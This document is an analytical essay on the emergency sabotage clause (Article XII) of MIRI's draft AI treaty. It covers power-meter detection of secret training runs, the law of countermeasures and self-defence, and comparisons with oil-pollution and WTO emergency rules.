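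The chips may exist but be doing something other than training, such as running a finished model for its users (inference). In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter distinguished undisguised training from inference in at least 96 per cent of five-minute observations, with false alarms in one per cent. They warn that the meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. They also had no measurements from a real data centre to check the result against.

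Even a very accurate test produces many false alarms if banned runs are rare. Over a day of observation, the same detector caught at least 87 per cent of the best-disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that there are about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If inspectors tested 500 data centres every day and the results were independent, they would get about 180 false alarms a year. If parties also attempted five banned runs a year, the inspectors would catch about four. An alarm would then be a good reason to send someone to inspect the site, but far too weak a reason to sabotage it.

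The meter also has to be on the building's power supply, so it is mainly useful for catching secret training in a declared data centre. For an undeclared site, A would have to combine satellite images, sales records and informants' reports. This evidence may show quite reliably that a large cluster exists but reveal little about what it is computing.

Under the treaty, B is in breach if the cluster is undeclared, whatever the chips are doing, so A has a ground for countermeasures even if it is wrong about the training run. But if A is wrong, it has no case for urgency, because there is no run that might finish before B replies. The interruption would also look much less proportionate if the cluster turned out to be running, for example, a translation service.

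A could also be right that B is training above the limit but wrong that this breaks the treaty, because the draft lets the technical body authorise such runs for purposes like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The United States and China would know of every authorisation, but a smaller party might not. A should at least ask the technical body whether it has approved the site. If B is a smaller country, A can probably ask without alerting B.

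If A skips notice, B cannot correct such mistakes before A acts, when A depends most on its own intelligence. A can recover part of this protection against error by telling B on the same day that it has interrupted the run and what would end the interruption. If B is innocent, it can then open the building to inspectors, and A can lift the measure.

By then B may have lost two days of work on 10,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, A would owe B about $1.2 million. If A had destroyed the cluster instead, replacing the chips alone would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and A would have used force against a state that had done nothing wrong.

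## A draft AI treaty's rule for emergency sabotage

Under the ordinary law of countermeasures, state A may interrupt state B's banned training run without notice, but A must first demand that B comply, must not use force, and bears the risk of a mistake. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty would give A much more freedom. It covers Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and in an emergency a party may take them before trying anything milder.

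### When a party may act

A party may take a Protective Action if it has "credible evidence" that another state or group is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the draft's limits, or intends to do so imminently. A could therefore act in the week before a banned run starts. Article 52(2) would not allow this, because it applies only after a breach.

The words "credible evidence" also move the risk of error from A to B. If the evidence turned out to be false, A could still have acted lawfully, and the draft does not require A to compensate B. An alarm from a power meter might count as credible even though most such alarms would be false.

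Any party may act, whereas the ordinary right to take countermeasures belongs to the injured state. The parties agree in advance that superintelligence would threaten all of them wherever someone built it, so A does not have to show that B's training run specially affects it.

Protective Actions "should be used as a last resort", so a party normally has to try other approaches first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Unlike Article 52(2), Article XII does not separately require a demand to the target, so A could act without revealing that it had found B's hidden cluster.

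The draft defines neither an emergency nor a time-sensitive situation. The second term is very loose, because every training run ends on some date. Under Article 52(2), A has to show that if it had given notice, it would have lost either the chance to take the measure or the right it wanted to protect. Article XII also contains a necessity test, but under that test the sabotage must be necessary to prevent the banned activity. A could meet it even if it had time to give a warning.

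### What a party may do

The draft lists cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters, the physical disabling of facilities and military action to destroy AI hardware. Unlike the law of countermeasures, Article XII does not require A to prefer reversible measures, although its proportionality requirement should rule out bombing a building if A could stop the software instead. A must limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory or changing B's government.

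The action has no maximum duration. It ends when the coalition of parties certifies that the activity has stopped, when B verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, or when A decides that the threat has passed. Certification may be hard to get if A is the United States or China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members of the treaty's Executive Council can veto decisions of its technical body, so A might block a certificate that would end its operation.

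The parties also promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocative, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. This goes beyond the general law, under which B could still respond to a lawful countermeasure with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending voluntary aid. The promise is least believable in the cases where it matters most, such as an air strike. China seems unlikely to treat an American strike on one of its data centres as unprovocative because of a clause it had signed years earlier.

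### What the parties can lawfully agree

States may replace much of the general law on countermeasures with treaty rules. Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the general rules do not apply "where and to the extent that" special rules govern the same matter. If A and B have both joined the treaty, B has accepted in advance that A may interrupt a banned run. A then does not need to justify the interruption as a countermeasure, and its failure to make a demand or give notice first does not make the interruption unlawful.

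It is less clear whether Article XII would replace Article 52(2) or apply alongside it. If A interrupted B's run and never published the explanation that Article XII requires, A might argue that its act was still a valid urgent countermeasure under the general law. According to the Commentary, a special rule displaces a general one only if the two conflict or the parties evidently meant one to exclude the other. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal considered a Mexican tax under the investment chapter of NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. The chapter neither provided for countermeasures nor prohibited them, so the tribunal applied the general law (United Nations).

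The draft does not exclude the general law either, so A's argument has a fair chance of succeeding. The parties could rule out this argument by agreeing that Article XII is the only basis on which one of them may sabotage another's AI development.

A treaty can't take away the rights of states that never joined it, but Article XII applies to non-parties, and to activities "in violation of" articles they never accepted. If B is a non-party, A is in the same position as a state whose rival has broken no treaty. MIRI's summary describes the article more cautiously, saying it "acknowledges the right of states" to act, but that acknowledgment can't give the parties any right against a non-party that they didn't already have.

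A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters. Under Article XV, it remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. A can argue that B accepted this when it joined, and treaties sometimes contain duties that outlast membership. That is a reasonable argument for interrupting a training run, but it would not justify force.

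The Commentary to Article 55 excludes agreements that would authorise acts contrary to peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can set aside, such as the ban on aggression. The UN Charter also prevails over other treaties where their obligations conflict. In a position paper on self-defence, Mexico (2025) recognises only self-defence and enforcement under the Security Council's powers as exceptions to the Charter's ban on force.

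MIRI's drafters based the rule on self-defence. In Article XII the parties declare that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the draft describes the development of superintelligence only as a threat. If nearly every state joined, the declaration would be serious evidence of how states now understand the Charter, but a smaller group cannot change the Charter's meaning for everyone else. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, has since presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, but a coalition has no wider right of self-defence than the state it is defending.

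Consent may be a better argument between parties to the treaty. A government can invite foreign forces onto its territory, and B arguably did so by joining. But lawyers disagree about whether a state can give such consent years in advance, and a strike is hard to call consensual if B's government orders the aircraft to turn back. Article XII could therefore make a cyber interruption lawful between parties, but probably not an air strike.

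### Why the drafters made the rule explicit

MIRI's drafters acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave such matters implicit. The drafters spelled them out because they think the treaty depends on deterrence and will deter better if governments know what will follow a violation. An explicit rule also lets the parties limit what they may do to each other. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, described by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), relies on a similar threat of sabotage, but without a treaty.

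The precedents MIRI cites are weaker than this reasoning. They include Stuxnet, the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use sabotage or force against a weapons programme, but not that the target had agreed to it. MIRI also cites the UN Charter's enforcement powers, to which states did agree, but the Charter gives the decision to the Security Council.

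Some governments might refuse to sign a treaty that authorises others to bomb them, which is a serious political drawback. But leaving the rule out would not stop a frightened government from acting, and it would remove the limits on how it acts. There is therefore a good case for an explicit rule if those limits work.

The most important limit is that the acting party must publicly explain the purpose of its action, identify the activities and assets it has targeted, state the conditions for ending the action, and promise to stop once B meets them. B then knows how to comply. Article 52(2) does not expressly require such an explanation.

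But A only has to publish the statement "as soon as security permits", and A decides when that is. A secret way into foreign networks may remain useful for many years, and A could claim all that time that publication would be unsafe. The official silence about Stuxnet has already lasted 16 years.

A defender of the draft can point out that the statement doesn't have to reveal A's methods. A also has a reason to publish it, because the promise that A's action will not justify force against A covers only actions that meet the article's requirements. But A has little use for that promise if it expects to remain anonymous.

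The Executive Council is supposed to review every Protective Action, but it can review only those it knows about, and Article XII does not require a confidential report in the meantime. If the United States carried out the sabotage, it could also veto a finding against itself. The review is therefore more useful against smaller parties, which have no veto. In an earlier version, MIRI's *Article XII*, the Council also had to report its review to a conference of all the parties. The November 2025 text drops this requirement, so smaller states may never learn what the Council concluded. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* called the earlier version a sketch. Borrowing from existing treaties could repair most of these gaps.

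### Treaties that already let a state act first

The best-known rule of this kind is *Article 51* of the UN Charter, which requires a state to report measures of self-defence "immediately" to the Security Council. In the Council's early years, some governments asked for a meeting to report, according to *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51*. Governments now usually send a letter. *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (2020) counts 100 cases up to January 2020. In the last of them, Iran reported on the same day that it had attacked an American air base in Iraq with missiles and that the operation was over. If a government can explain a missile attack within a day, it can probably explain as quickly why it interrupted a training run.

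The Charter sets no penalty for failing to report, but in 1986 the ICJ treated such a failure as possible evidence that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. An AI treaty could go further and presume that an unreported act of sabotage was not a Protective Action.

A closer model comes from the law of the sea. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Two years later governments agreed on a convention for such cases, which South Africa reproduced in its act on the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1987). The convention allows a coastal state to act against a foreign ship on the high seas if an accident threatens its coast with serious oil pollution. The state must normally consult the ship's flag state first. In cases of "extreme urgency" it may act at once, but must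 then promptly notify the states and owners concerned and the responsible UN agency.

Like Article XII, this convention covers a danger that has not yet caused damage, requires no earlier breach and allows destruction. But its safeguards are much stronger than Article XII's. A state that does more than is reasonably necessary must pay for the excess damage, and either side can take the dispute to conciliation and then to arbitration. In the convention, governments accepted that other states could destroy private tankers, but they excluded warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. Article XII would expose secret government projects to sabotage.

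The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a milder rule for surges in imports. Under its *Agreement on Safeguards*, a government may raise tariffs provisionally in "critical circumstances", when delay would cause damage that is difficult to repair. The government needs clear evidence that the imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury to a domestic industry. It must notify a WTO committee before it acts, but may leave consultations until immediately afterwards. The tariff can last at most 200 days. If the full investigation finds no serious injury or threat of it, the government should promptly refund the money.

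### Choices for an emergency clause

| Rule | Who first judges urgency | Notice or report | Time limit | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 52(2) | Injured state, at its own risk | No deadline stated | Until the target complies | Only if both sides have accepted a court or tribunal |
| Article XII of the draft | Acting party | Public statement, as soon as security permits | None | Executive Council, by consensus |
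| Self-defence under the UN Charter | State defending itself | Immediate report to the Security Council | Until the Council has taken the necessary measures | Security Council, if it chooses |
| Oil pollution convention | Coastal state | Without delay | Until the danger has passed | Conciliation, then arbitration |
| WTO provisional safeguards | Importing state | To a committee beforehand | 200 days | Committee and WTO dispute settlement |

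Under each of these rules, the acting state is the first to judge whether the situation is urgent. An AI treaty could hardly avoid this, because a council that meets for two days may be too late to stop a three-day run. But the treaty could replace "time-sensitive" with a condition that others can check afterwards, such as evidence that the run would have finished, or the chips would have disappeared, before B had to answer an inquiry.

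Notice should have a fixed deadline. A workable rule would give A 24 hours after the interruption to tell B and a reviewing body, in confidence, what it has done and what would end the interruption. A public statement could follow within a month, and A could still keep its methods and informants secret. The WTO agreement similarly protects some confidential information but still requires notice.

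The time limit could be two weeks, with an extension if B refused to admit inspectors. A time limit cannot reverse the destruction of chips, so the emergency procedure should allow only interruptions that A can lift, and a slower procedure should govern destruction.

Review is the hardest part to design. Barring the acting party from the vote would not work while the Council has only two members, because China alone would then judge an American operation. An outside panel would be fairer, but it would have to exist before the emergency. Under the oil convention, appointing conciliators can take about four months, and they then have up to a year to make a recommendation. That is fast enough for settling compensation but too slow for deciding whether an interruption should continue next week.

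The United States and China might still refuse to let any panel overrule them. They could more easily accept a duty to pay for mistakes, as under the WTO's refund rule. If one state interrupted a compliant cluster of 10,000 chips for two weeks, the lost computing would cost about $8.4 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. A government confident enough in its evidence to sabotage another state could afford to promise that amount in advance.
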